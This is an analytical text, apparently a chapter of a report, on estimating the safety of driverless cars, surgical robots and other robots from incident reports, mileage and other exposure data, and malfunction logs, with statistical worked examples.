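The gap between human drivers and all driverless cars is 37.5 percentage points. Counting only occupied driverless cars reduces it to 21.8 points, so empty cars account for (37.5 − 21.8) / 37.5, or about 42 percent of the gap. The correction is imperfect because a car with a paying passenger may drive on different roads, at different times and at higher speeds than an empty one. The comparison also includes only 80 crashes of occupied driverless cars.

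The narratives are the weakest part of the reports, because they often leave out facts that the company entered elsewhere on the same form. Jang looked at crashes that the language model had classified as too minor for the police even though another field recorded an injury, an airbag deployment or a police agency. In almost all of them, the narrative left that fact out. Narratives omitted the injury in 18 of 241 crashes, the airbag in 20 of 112 and the police in 237 of 512. These are minimum figures, since Jang didn't count omissions in crashes that the model had classified as serious for another reason. A database built from the narratives alone would make the crashes look milder than they were.

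The wording of the narratives also seems to influence which vehicle appears to have hit the other. According to the point-of-contact fields, the automated vehicle was the striking one in 26 crashes. The language model was instructed to ignore fault and consider only the geometry, but it identified just 7 of the 26 from the narratives. Jang attributes this to the operators' framing, and used the contact fields instead for the result on rear-end crashes.

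However, the operators fill in those fields too. Several commenters on the order asked for independent verification, but NHTSA declined because it would delay the reports. The agency does compare the reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. This check is needed because a company can leave out important facts, as Cruise did when it omitted the dragging in San Francisco.

### How automated vehicles crash

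In all twelve of Jang's comparisons, which varied the definitions of driverless operation and of severity, two types of crash made up a much smaller share of ADS crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the first type, one vehicle turns across another's path, typically by turning left in front of oncoming traffic. With remote operators included, their share of ADS crashes was 0.23 to 0.46 times their share of human drivers' crashes. The second type is single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, for which the range was 0.19 to 0.56.

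The result for single-vehicle crashes is the more reliable of the two. The language model got the crash type right in only 74 percent of the cases that Jang could check, but it recognized all 59 crashes that the form's own fields identified as single-vehicle. It also wrongly labeled some others as single-vehicle, so correcting its errors makes these crashes even rarer and strengthens the finding.

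No field in the crash reports identifies turns across a path, so Jang couldn't directly measure how accurately the model classified them. The model would have to miss more than half of them to account for the whole difference between the ADS and human shares. Jang also counted, without using the model, every ADS crash in which either vehicle was making a left turn or a U-turn. This deliberately generous count still gave a share below the human one in the basic comparisons, but above it once Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which ADS vehicles drive. The finding therefore still depends partly on how the model classified the narratives.

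Neither result proves that automated vehicles are better at turning or at avoiding poles, because one type of crash can make up a smaller share of the total simply because other types increase. Suppose human drivers have 20 single-vehicle crashes and 80 others over some distance. If robotaxis had the same 20 over that distance but 180 others, because people kept running into them, the single-vehicle share would fall from 20 to 10 percent without any improvement. Jang notes that a study with mileage data from Waymo found real reductions in single-vehicle and intersection crashes, which makes this explanation less likely for that company.

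Jang's third result is that automated vehicles rarely hit the car in front. The method behind it, quasi-induced exposure, uses how often a group of vehicles is hit from behind to estimate how much that group drives. A driver waiting at a red light has little influence over whether the car behind stops in time, so the cars hit from behind should be roughly a random sample of the cars on the road.

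Let *E* be the group's exposure, *r* the rate at which its vehicles run into the car ahead, and *k* the rate at which others run into them. The ratio of the two kinds of crash is

*Q* = (*r* × *E*) / (*k* × *E*) = *r* / *k*.

The unknown exposure cancels out of the ratio *Q*. For human drivers, *Q* is 1, because a rear-end crash between two of them has one striking car and one struck car. For driverless vehicles, Jang found a ratio of 0.121 (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), which means they rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle rear-ended them. Without the dominant operator the ratio is similar, at 0.143, but so few crashes remain that the interval widens to between 0 and 0.45.

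The method assumes that *k* is the same for both groups. If robotaxis brake abruptly and surprise the drivers behind them, their *k* is higher, and the method overstates how well they avoid the car ahead. But for robotaxis to be no better than people, other drivers would have to hit them about eight times as often per mile as they hit human-driven cars (1 / 0.121 = 8.3), or more than four times as often at the upper end of the interval. A smaller bias could still exaggerate the advantage. If others hit robotaxis twice as often, the corrected ratio would be 0.24 instead of 0.121.

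Jang looked for this bias by checking how often the ADS vehicle was stationary in rear-end crashes. It was stationary in 52 percent of them, compared with 65 percent for human-driven vehicles, and Jang concludes that the data don't show the bias. The check could easily miss hard braking, though, because a car that is still slowing down when another vehicle hits it isn't stationary. Speed records from the seconds before each crash would be a better test, but the public files don't include them.

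In other types of crash, the automated vehicle was stationary far more often than a human-driven one in the same position:

| Type of crash | ADS vehicle stationary | Human-driven vehicle stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Sideswipe, same direction | 64.7% | 6.3% |
| One vehicle turns into the other's path | 41.7% | 5.4% |
| Both going straight on crossing roads | 20.0% | 0.4% |

These figures have two possible explanations. The car may have detected a careless driver and stopped in time to reduce the impact, or it may have stopped where nobody expected it to and obstructed traffic. To tell which happened, an engineer would need to know why the car stopped and how long it had been standing there, but the operator can leave both out of the narrative. The 2025 threshold makes the question harder to study because it excludes many of the minor crashes in which another driver hits a stationary robotaxi.

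## When can incident counts be turned into failure rates?

Jang could compare types of crashes without mileage data, but calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven. Calculating a failure rate for any other robot requires an equivalent measure of exposure.

### Why a count rises

Because *N* = *E* × *h* × *p* (exposure times incidents per unit of exposure times the share recorded), the changes between two years also multiply:

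*N*₂ / *N*₁ = (*E*₂ / *E*₁) × (*h*₂ / *h*₁) × (*p*₂ / *p*₁).

Suppose a database has 40 entries on delivery robots one year and 80 the next. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Miles driven | Incidents per mile | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| More robots | Doubled | Same | Same |
| Worse robots | Same | Doubled | Same |
| More press attention | Same | Same | Doubled |
| Many more robots, each safer | Quadrupled | Halved | Same |

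A city might want to ban the robots in the second case but not those in the third, even though the count is the same in both. Exposure seems to have mattered a lot for early self-driving test cars. *Autonomous Vehicles*, which covers the first dozen or so reported accidents, found a correlation of 0.73 between the number of accidents in a month and the miles driven autonomously.

Lin and colleagues argue that exposure, such as miles driven, should be part of the question rather than a correction added afterwards. Robotaxis can have more crashes this year than last year but fewer crashes per mile.

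### Automated vehicles in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues tried to answer both questions for automated vehicles in the United States. They took the crashes from NHTSA's files and estimated the mileage themselves:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | × 0.58 |

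(They give the last rate as 5.4, presumably because they used unrounded mileage.) Crashes nearly doubled, but mileage more than tripled, so the rate fell by about 42 percent.

The crash counts come from official filings, but the mileage is much less certain. For 2024, the team used an industry association's running totals of 44 million miles by about June 2023, 70 million by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025, and assumed steady growth between those dates. No such total was available for the end of 2025, so the team took the about 170 million miles Waymo had driven by then and scaled that up using Waymo's share of the industry.

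They had two estimates of that share, 49 percent and 68 percent, and used an average. This gave roughly 300 million miles for the whole industry since it began, of which about 113 million came before 2025. Using each estimate separately gives quite different rates:

| Waymo's assumed share | Industry total by end of 2025 | Miles in 2025 | Crashes per million miles | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
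| 49% | 347 million | 234 million | 4.4 | −54% |
| Average | 300 million | 187 million | 5.5 | −42% |
| 68% | 250 million | 137 million | 7.5 | −21% |

The 68 percent figure is Waymo's share of crash reports, which equals its share of miles only if Waymo's cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's. If they crash less often, Waymo's share of miles is higher than 68 percent, the industry's total mileage is lower than estimated, and the 2025 rate is above 7.5.

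Waymo's mileage sets an upper limit on the 2025 rate. *Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), puts Waymo's total driverless mileage at 50 million miles by the end of 2024. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, puts it at 170.7 million by the end of 2025. Waymo therefore drove about 121 million miles in 2025. Even if no other company had driven that year, the rate would have been 8.4 per million miles, a tenth below the 2024 figure.

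The looser reporting rules of June 2025 are a bigger problem because they lower *p* partway through the second year, which looks exactly like a fall in *h*. Mengesha and colleagues don't mention the looser rules in their calculation.

To produce the whole decline, the new rules would have had to remove about 70 percent of the reports after mid-June if companies drove 187 million miles that year, or about 35 percent if they drove 137 million, the lower estimate. This assumes that the true crash rate stayed at 9.4 per million miles. At that rate, companies would have had about 1,760 crashes to report under the old rules over 187 million miles, but they reported 1,021. The calculation also assumes that roughly 60 percent of the year's driving came after the change, since Waymo passed 100 million miles in July.

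The second figure is plausible. Teoh and colleagues judged 78 percent of the crashes from 2021 to 2024 too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. But companies must still report a minor crash if the robotaxi hit something, and even a light bump can break a sensor worth more than the $1,000 threshold. The crash rate probably did fall in 2025, but these figures can't show by how much.

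Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 91 percent probability that mileage rose while crashes per mile fell. Their calculation allows for an error of about 10 percent in each year's crash count, but the new reporting rules could have changed the count by much more. Analysts could avoid this problem by counting only the kinds of crashes that companies had to report both before and after the rules changed in June 2025.

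### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

Studies of a single company don't need an estimate for the whole industry. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city, and its researchers have used it to compare the company's crashes with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the largest of their journal papers that Jang reviews, covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. It found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. According to updated figures on Waymo's website, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers.

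Teoh and colleagues work at or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, which funded their study. They read the narrative of every crash reported from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the car. At least two of the three authors had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. They counted the "maybes" as crashes, which makes Waymo's record look worse.

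That left 64 crashes in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars didn't operate at the time. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

The result depends on the judgment about police reports. Companies had to report even the slightest scrape, whereas most human drivers would drive away from one. Before that judgment, the sample included 372 reported crashes of Waymo's driverless cars, or about 7.4 per million miles. Comparing that figure with the human rate of 4.06 would make Waymo's cars appear to crash 83 percent more often than people do.

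Another common mistake is to compare a rate that counts crashes with one that counts crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo reports that the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. The human rate is therefore 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company's fleet rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with 3.3.

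The mileage also makes it possible to check Jang's result for rear-end crashes, which assumed that other drivers don't hit robotaxis from behind unusually often. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often per mile than they did human-driven cars, although the interval runs from 65 percent less to 3 percent more. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human-driven cars did. Jang's ratio is therefore unlikely to result from robotaxis braking abruptly and getting hit more often.

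### How often do people crash?

The human side of the comparison is less settled than it looks. These are the two estimates of how many injury crashes human drivers have per million miles in the same three cities:

| City | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 |

One reason for the gap is that people don't report every crash to the police. A federal study estimated that about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human rate, in effect dividing it by 0.68. Applying the same correction to the figures from Teoh and colleagues gives 1.96 for Phoenix and 2.54 for Los Angeles, almost exactly Waymo's numbers. Without the correction, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo acknowledges that underreporting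 may vary between places, so a national correction may not fit each city.

In San Francisco, the correction raises 1.27 only to 1.87. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in San Francisco itself. Waymo gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most, and crash rates tend to be higher in dense areas. Waymo's method is closer to the right comparison here, but it is more complicated and harder for outsiders to check. The choice of method greatly affects the results for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes and 76 percent fewer injury crashes, whereas Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes.

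Both benchmarks describe average drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating this average doesn't make a vehicle "safe", because the average reflects how people do drive, not how well they could. Insurance data allow a somewhat harder test, because they can be used to compare automated vehicles with newer cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than for drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance. Insurance claims can also include crashes that nobody reports to the police, although they miss those that people settle privately.

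### How independent are the studies?

The study by Teoh and colleagues is more independent than Waymo's own research, but it isn't a separate measurement, because its mileage comes from the paper by Kusano and colleagues and Waymo wrote the crash narratives. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for such studies. On Waymo's website, under the heading of research partners, the institute's chief research officer praises the company's openness.

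Lin and colleagues see this as a common problem, because the company that runs a system usually has the best data on it and an interest in the result. They don't think this invalidates such studies, but they call for open methods and, where possible, independent replication.

For Waymo's crash rate to match that of human drivers, the company would have had to drive about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it reported, or Teoh and colleagues would have had to misjudge 139 of the 308 driverless crashes they considered too minor for the police. They found signs of police involvement in 16 percent of all the crashes in that category. If the same share of Waymo's minor crashes should have counted, its rate would rise to about 2.3 per million miles, still 44 percent below the human rate. Such errors could change the size of the difference but are unlikely to eliminate it.

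The result doesn't extend to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used mileage that companies had filed with California regulators. In San Francisco, it found about 14 crashes of any severity per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars, compared with 59 and 64 for Cruise's under its two permits. Cruise's rate was well above the human benchmark. A combined rate for "robotaxis" would have hidden the difference between the two companies.

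California's filings also show that regulators can collect mileage without relying on companies to volunteer it. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies nationwide to report miles every month by location, separately for driverless and supervised driving.

### Rates from a handful of events

Most robots have far fewer recorded incidents than Waymo, and chance can then have a large effect on the rate. The standard tool is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events happen in a given period if they occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the expected number is *μ*, the probability of exactly *k* events is

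*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−*μ*) × *μ*^*k* / *k*!

The probability of no events is therefore *e*^(−*μ*), which falls to 5 percent when *μ* is 3.0. So after *n* units of exposure without an event, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no events would have been less than 5 percent.

Waymo's figures show why the rule is needed. The company reports 100 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it has had none in either city. It has driven 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so the upper bound is 3 / 67.1, or 0.04 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it has driven only 8.6 million miles, and the upper bound of 0.35 is above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet with the same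 crash rate would have had none about 15 percent of the time.

Deaths are rarer still. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of also having none. Waymo would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash before the upper bound on its rate fell below the human rate.

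If analysts have observed *k* events, and *k* is at least one, they can calculate an exact 95 percent Poisson interval for the expected number of events. The lower end is the expected number at which the chance of *k* or more events is 2.5 percent, and the upper end is the expected number at which the chance of *k* or fewer is 2.5 percent.

Imagine a company with 200 humanoid robots that each work 1,000 hours a year around people, for a total of 200,000 robot-hours. The table shows what different numbers of injuries would reveal about the injury rate:

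| Injuries in the year | Observed rate per 100,000 hours | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 to 5.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.4 to 9.2 |

(The first row uses the 3/*n* rule.) If the company had one injury and a competitor with the same number of hours had four, customers could be wrong to conclude that the competitor's robots were four times as dangerous. Even if both fleets were equally dangerous, five injuries would split at least that unevenly 37.5 percent of the time.

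To show that its robots injure fewer than one person per million hours, the company would need 3 million hours without an injury. Its 200 robots would together take 15 years to work that many hours. By then it would have replaced their software many times, and hours worked under an old version may be weak evidence about the current one.

Shared software also weakens the assumption that injuries are independent. If an update makes every robot in the fleet swing its arm too far, ten injuries may follow within a week. An interval that treats them as ten separate accidents will be too narrow.

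The calculation so far assumes that the company records every injury. If only a share *p* of injuries is recorded, the upper bound after a year with no recorded injuries becomes 3 / (*n* × *p*). Suppose a researcher finds no injuries from this fleet in a news-based database that captures 1.6 percent of such injuries, the lower of the invented rates used earlier for news filters. The upper bound is then 94 injuries per 100,000 hours, or nearly 190 a year in this fleet, so the empty search result would be almost worthless as evidence of safety.

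### Denominators for other robots

No other kind of robot has public exposure data as detailed as Waymo's. Companies often have such data but little reason to publish it.

| Robot | Possible denominator | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Robots in use | The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, which publishes yearly estimates |
| Factory arm | Operating hours, or entries into the robot's work area | Employers, if they keep the logs |
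| Delivery robot | Miles or deliveries | Operators, which tend to announce round-number milestones |
| Delivery drone | Flights or flight hours | Operators |
| Surgical robot | Operations | Manufacturers and hospitals |
| Humanoid | Hours spent near people | Manufacturers and their customers |

The number of robots in use is the easiest figure to find for factories, but a crude measure of exposure. An arm that runs three shifts a day counts the same as one that runs a single shift, and an arm behind a locked fence counts the same as one that hands parts to a worker.

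Operating hours are a better denominator, but they can also mislead, because many serious factory accidents happen when someone enters a robot's enclosure to clear a jam or clean a sensor. Suppose one in 100,000 such entries leads to an injury. An old robot that jams every 10 hours would cause one injury per million operating hours, while a new one that jams every 50 hours would cause 0.2. The new robot causes a fifth as many injuries per hour, but each entry is just as dangerous. An employer choosing between the robots needs the rate per hour, while a maintenance worker or an engineer designing the gate needs the rate per entry.

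Deliveries are a poor substitute for miles if the routes change. If a company moves its robots from a college campus to a city center, they may travel farther and cross more roads per delivery, so collisions per delivery could rise even if the robots drive as well as before. For humanoids, total operating hours would include time alone in a laboratory, where they can't injure anyone. Hours near people would be more useful, but someone would have to define "near" and program the robots to log those hours.

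Until companies publish such data, outsiders can at least ask for the denominator whenever a company announces a safety record, because a report of no injuries doesn't limit the injury rate without one. For example, no injuries in a million deliveries would limit the rate to about three per million, provided that the company would have known about every injury.

### Does a stable bias cancel out?

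Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than levels because a constant *p* cancels out when years are compared. They require the measurement method to stay the same, but the crash reports of 2024 and 2025 do not meet that condition.

In their study of chatbots and self-harm, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold between 2024 and 2025. If *p* had been stable, matching entries should have risen by the same factor. Instead they rose sixfold in AIID, from 2 to 12, and nearly tenfold in AIM, from 8 to 77. Entries per harmful conversation therefore apparently rose about 3.6-fold in AIID and nearly sixfold in AIM.

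The AIID numbers are so small that chance alone would produce a jump at least that large about 6 percent of the time. AIM's increase is too large to be explained by chance, although much of it comes from duplicates and general stories about the problem. The estimate of harm is also rough. Even so, press coverage of the subject grew sharply as lawsuits followed, so *p* is unlikely to have stayed the same. Coverage of humanoid robots could also grow after a first widely reported death, or shrink if journalists lose interest in videos of them falling over.

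A bias can also fail to cancel even if nothing about the reporting changes. Suppose the press reports 1 percent of harmless robot falls and 50 percent of injuries, and that both shares stay constant:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless falls | 1,000 | 500 |
| Injuries | 20 | 40 |
| **All incidents** | **1,020** | **540** |
| Entries about falls | 10 | 5 |
| Entries about injuries | 10 | 20 |
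| **All entries** | **20** | **25** |

The total number of incidents nearly halves, but the number of database entries rises by a quarter because a larger share of the incidents are the kind the press covers. The separate trends for falls and injuries are both correct. The argument about stable bias therefore works best for one narrow kind of incident at a time.

Airbag deployments in the crash data are good candidates for calculating failure rates because they are hard to overlook and companies had to report them both before and after the rules changed in 2025. An older worked example on Waymo's website lists 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, a distance the company reached in the first half of 2025. By June 2026, it had about 80 in 271.3 million miles. The roughly 46 later crashes happened over about 200 million miles, so the rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million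 miles, and the 95 percent intervals for the two periods don't overlap.

This is better evidence of a real decline than the industry-wide figures, because the threshold for minor damage doesn't affect it. But it covers only one company, and Waymo may have revised which crashes it counts between the two dates. Waymo also expanded over the same period, so part of the decline could come from driving more miles on easier streets.

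## What do malfunctions and near misses reveal that injuries do not?

Failures that hurt nobody are far more common than injuries, so they can expose a fault sooner. Suppose a humanoid's arm sometimes jerks without warning, and one jerk in 200 injures somebody. Engineers who log every jerk can start looking for the cause after the first few, while engineers who wait for an injury will start after 200 jerks on average. Whether a particular jerk hurts someone depends largely on who is standing nearby, which has nothing to do with the fault.

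Hospitals and airlines already study malfunctions and near misses. According to Winfield and colleagues, staff in England's National Health Service report more than 2 million safety incidents a year, about 50,000 of which cause moderate or severe harm or death. Airlines investigate near misses such as a rejected take-off traced to a poorly specified maintenance procedure. These internal inquiries take days or weeks, and safety teams keep them separate from disciplinary action so that staff will speak openly.

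### The accident triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety textbooks often draw the three groups as a triangle with the major injuries at the top. The ratio alone does not establish that a company that reduces its less serious accidents will also have fewer serious ones.

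Preventing minor accidents also prevents serious ones if the same fault causes both. *Beyond the Safety Triangle* gives the example of an object that falls from a crane and may kill someone, graze them or miss. Securing the load prevents all three outcomes. But a ratio between minor and serious accidents doesn't show that they share a cause. Lighter parts might have prevented some of the overexertion claims in Ohio, but they wouldn't protect anyone from a robot that restarts during cleaning.

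*Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015) notes that most countries' accident statistics form a pyramid like Heinrich's, but leaves open whether minor accidents hold useful lessons about serious ones. In construction, *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People* points to very strong evidence that the ratio of minor to serious accidents isn't fixed. This has led safety researchers to suspect that deaths and serious injuries have different causes from minor injuries and need their own prevention measures.

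We therefore learn little from the total number of near misses alone. The most useful near misses are those that a small change in timing or position could have made deadly, such as a robot arm swinging past a worker's head, rather than a robot dropping a paper cup.

### 10,624 reports on surgical robots

One of the largest public collections of robot malfunction reports covers surgical robots. In the dominant system, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, a surgeon's hand movements at a console control small instruments inside the patient. Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they learn that a device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

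Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues used language-processing software to find and sort reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, and checked the results by hand (*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, 2016). They found 10,624 reports, 98 percent from manufacturers and distributors. These included 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations over the same period.

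Only 5 of the 144 death reports described a malfunction, even though the totals look like Heinrich's triangle, with about 10 injuries and 56 malfunctions for every death. For the 86 deaths reported by the end of 2012, the reporters attributed half to the inherent risks and complications of surgery, 12 percent to the patient's history or health, and 7 percent to mistakes by the surgical team. Reports of the other 31 percent gave no cause, so some of those deaths could have involved unrecorded malfunctions.

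The reported death rate also varied by type of operation. From 2007 to 2013, it was 52.2 per 100,000 operations in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, compared with 5.7 in gynecology, urology and general surgery. Even if a manufacturer halved the number of malfunctions, the number of deaths might hardly change.

Injuries are more closely linked to malfunctions, since about a third of the injury reports describe one. The link is much stronger for some faults than for others:

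| Malfunction | Reports | Share with an injury or death | Share in which surgeons switched to a non-robotic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| System error | 536 | 4.5% | 61.6% |
| Video or imaging problem | 275 | 6.5% | 52.7% |
| Broken piece fell into the patient | 1,557 | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| Electrical arcing or damaged instrument cover | 1,111 | 17.4% | 1.6% |
| Instrument moved or switched by itself, or failed to respond | 1,078 | 5.0% | 8.6% |
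| Other, mostly broken cables and instruments | 5,092 | 1.1% | 1.2% |

Some reports belong in more than one row. One in six reports of arcing involved an injury or death, compared with about one in 90 in the "other" group. Broken cables are the most common problem, so an engineer who looked only at the total would start there. One who looked only at injuries would start with arcing but might overlook system errors, which rarely injured anyone but usually forced the surgeon to abandon the robot.

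System errors seldom cause injuries, partly because they come from the robot's own safety checks. A preprint of the study, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015), lists the most frequent error codes. The most common fault is a mismatch between two sensors that measure the angle of the same joint. The robot then stops in a safe state until staff restart it. AIID would usually leave out a stop like this, even though the stop can show a designer that a sensor is wearing out.

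Staff caught another 1,019 malfunctions before the operation began. They postponed the operation or switched to another method in only 22 of these cases.

Instruments that move by themselves are closer to the crane example, because the same fault can be harmless or serious. During a heart bypass described in a 2010 report, an instrument seemed stuck, then jumped forward and punctured an artery. The surgeon cut out the damaged section and completed the bypass with the healthy part, and the company replaced a component of the robot's arm. If the instrument had jumped in open space, the patient would have been unharmed, but the company would still have had to replace that component.

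### More reports from the same robots

Reports per year rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while operations rose tenfold. Much of the difference probably comes from changes in reporting. Intuitive changed its reporting practice in 2012, mostly for broken instrument cables, and reports of broken instruments jumped soon afterwards. In early 2013 the FDA and the press also raised concerns about robotic surgery. Reported events reached about 1,000 per 100,000 operations that year, up from an average of about 550 between 2004 and 2011. Injuries and deaths stayed fairly constant at about 83 per 100,000.

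Late reports also distort the yearly counts. In 2013, the FDA received reports of 938 injuries and 58 deaths. At a rate of 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations, that total would require about 1.2 million operations, more than two thirds of all those performed from 2007 to 2013. Many of the events must therefore have happened in earlier years. Alemzadeh and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating rates from the date of the event instead of the report.

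Late reporting remains common. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined 4.4 million manufacturers' reports on all kinds of devices from September 2019 to December 2022. Companies had filed 71 percent of them within the 30-day limit and 14 percent late, and two thirds of the late ones took more than six months. The rest had missing or invalid dates. (A press release, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, puts the number that missed the deadline at over 1.2 million. That total apparently includes the reports with bad dates, since only about 600,000 were demonstrably late.)

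Fourteen percent of malfunction reports were late, compared with 7 percent of death reports, which makes malfunction reports less useful as early warnings. But three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the average is weak evidence about surgical robots in particular.

Many malfunctions are never reported to the FDA. MAUDE contains a malfunction for 0.46 percent of robotic operations, while studies by individual hospitals found an average of 3 percent. The gap depends on what each study counted. The largest study in the preprint's list, with 8,240 operations at 11 institutions, found a rate of 0.4 percent, but it counted only critical failures. Even so, a hospital has little reason to report a fault that its staff fixed in two minutes, so the true rate is probably well above MAUDE's.

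### What robots' own logs add

Recent figures from Intuitive's own database suggest how much the FDA's database, MAUDE, leaves out. Pham (2025), in *AUA 2025*, describes the physician Marco Paciotti's analysis of 1.84 million operations performed worldwide in 2022 with da Vinci X and Xi robots. The robot issued at least one troubleshooting alert in 2.45 percent of them, or about 45,000 operations. By comparison, Hsieh and Huang (2025), in *Adverse events and device malfunctions in da Vinci robotic surgery*, found 66,651 reports of any kind in MAUDE for the ten and a half years up to June 2025.

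The two sources also differ on how often surgical teams gave up on the robot:

| Per 100,000 operations | Intuitive's database, 2022 | MAUDE, 2015–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations aborted | 70 | 2.1 |
| Operations converted to another method | 50 | 21.8 |

Intuitive's database has about 33 times as many aborted operations per 100,000 as MAUDE. The two sources cover different years and robot models and may define an aborted operation differently, so this ratio can't be used to correct MAUDE's rate. But no plausible difference between the models seems large enough to explain the gap.

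Hsieh and Huang found 58 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations, compared with 83 in the earlier study, but the difference doesn't prove that the robots became safer. The earlier study divided by US operations. The new total of 15.9 million operations is so large that it must include most of the world, and injuries abroad may be less likely to be reported to an American regulator.

Their comparison between models needs similar caution. Injury reports were 30 times as frequent for the da Vinci SP, which operates through a single incision, as for the X and Xi, but death reports were only six times as frequent. Surgeons may use the SP for different patients, and the company may report injuries involving the SP more thoroughly. Deaths are harder to leave out, so the ratio for deaths may be less distorted. Hsieh and Huang recommend registries that follow every operation from the start, including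 those without problems.

Automatic logs have a different gap, because they contain only faults the robot can detect. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026) covers 140 reports to the Australian regulator about robots and navigation systems for joint replacement. Eleven reports from early 2025 described the same software fault in one knee system. The system was supposed to warn surgeons if a planned cut would notch the front of the thigh bone, which makes a later fracture more likely, but no warning appeared. A log of alerts would have shown nothing unusual, because the fault was a missing alert.

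Only one of the eleven reports mentioned a consequence during surgery, a cut that the surgeon had to smooth by hand, so a register of serious injuries would probably have missed the whole cluster. All eleven described the same bug, but they were spread across four of the regulator's categories, with five under "protective measures", three under software, two under output problems and one under mechanical failure. Rowe and Rowe found the cluster by reading the descriptions.

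### California's disengagement reports

Developers of automated cars have their own near-miss data. From 2014, California required companies to report each time a test driver took over from the automated system because of a technical failure or other concern. These events, called disengagements, accompanied the mileage that each company drove. The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

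Miles per disengagement can be calculated when both events and miles are reported, but it is a poor way to rank companies because it depends partly on when drivers are told to take over. In an invented example, two companies run identical software, which gets into difficulty 100 times in 100,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, so it reports 100 disengagements. The second tells them to wait until a collision looks likely, so it reports 10. The second company appears ten times as good, although its tests are more dangerous.

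Lin and colleagues add that companies choose different vehicles, routes and testing strategies. A car tested on a wide suburban road will need less help than one tested in a crowded city center. The reports also leave out private roads, simulation, tests in other states and service under the permits that California issues for deployment after testing, so they can omit a company's most mature driving. The California DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

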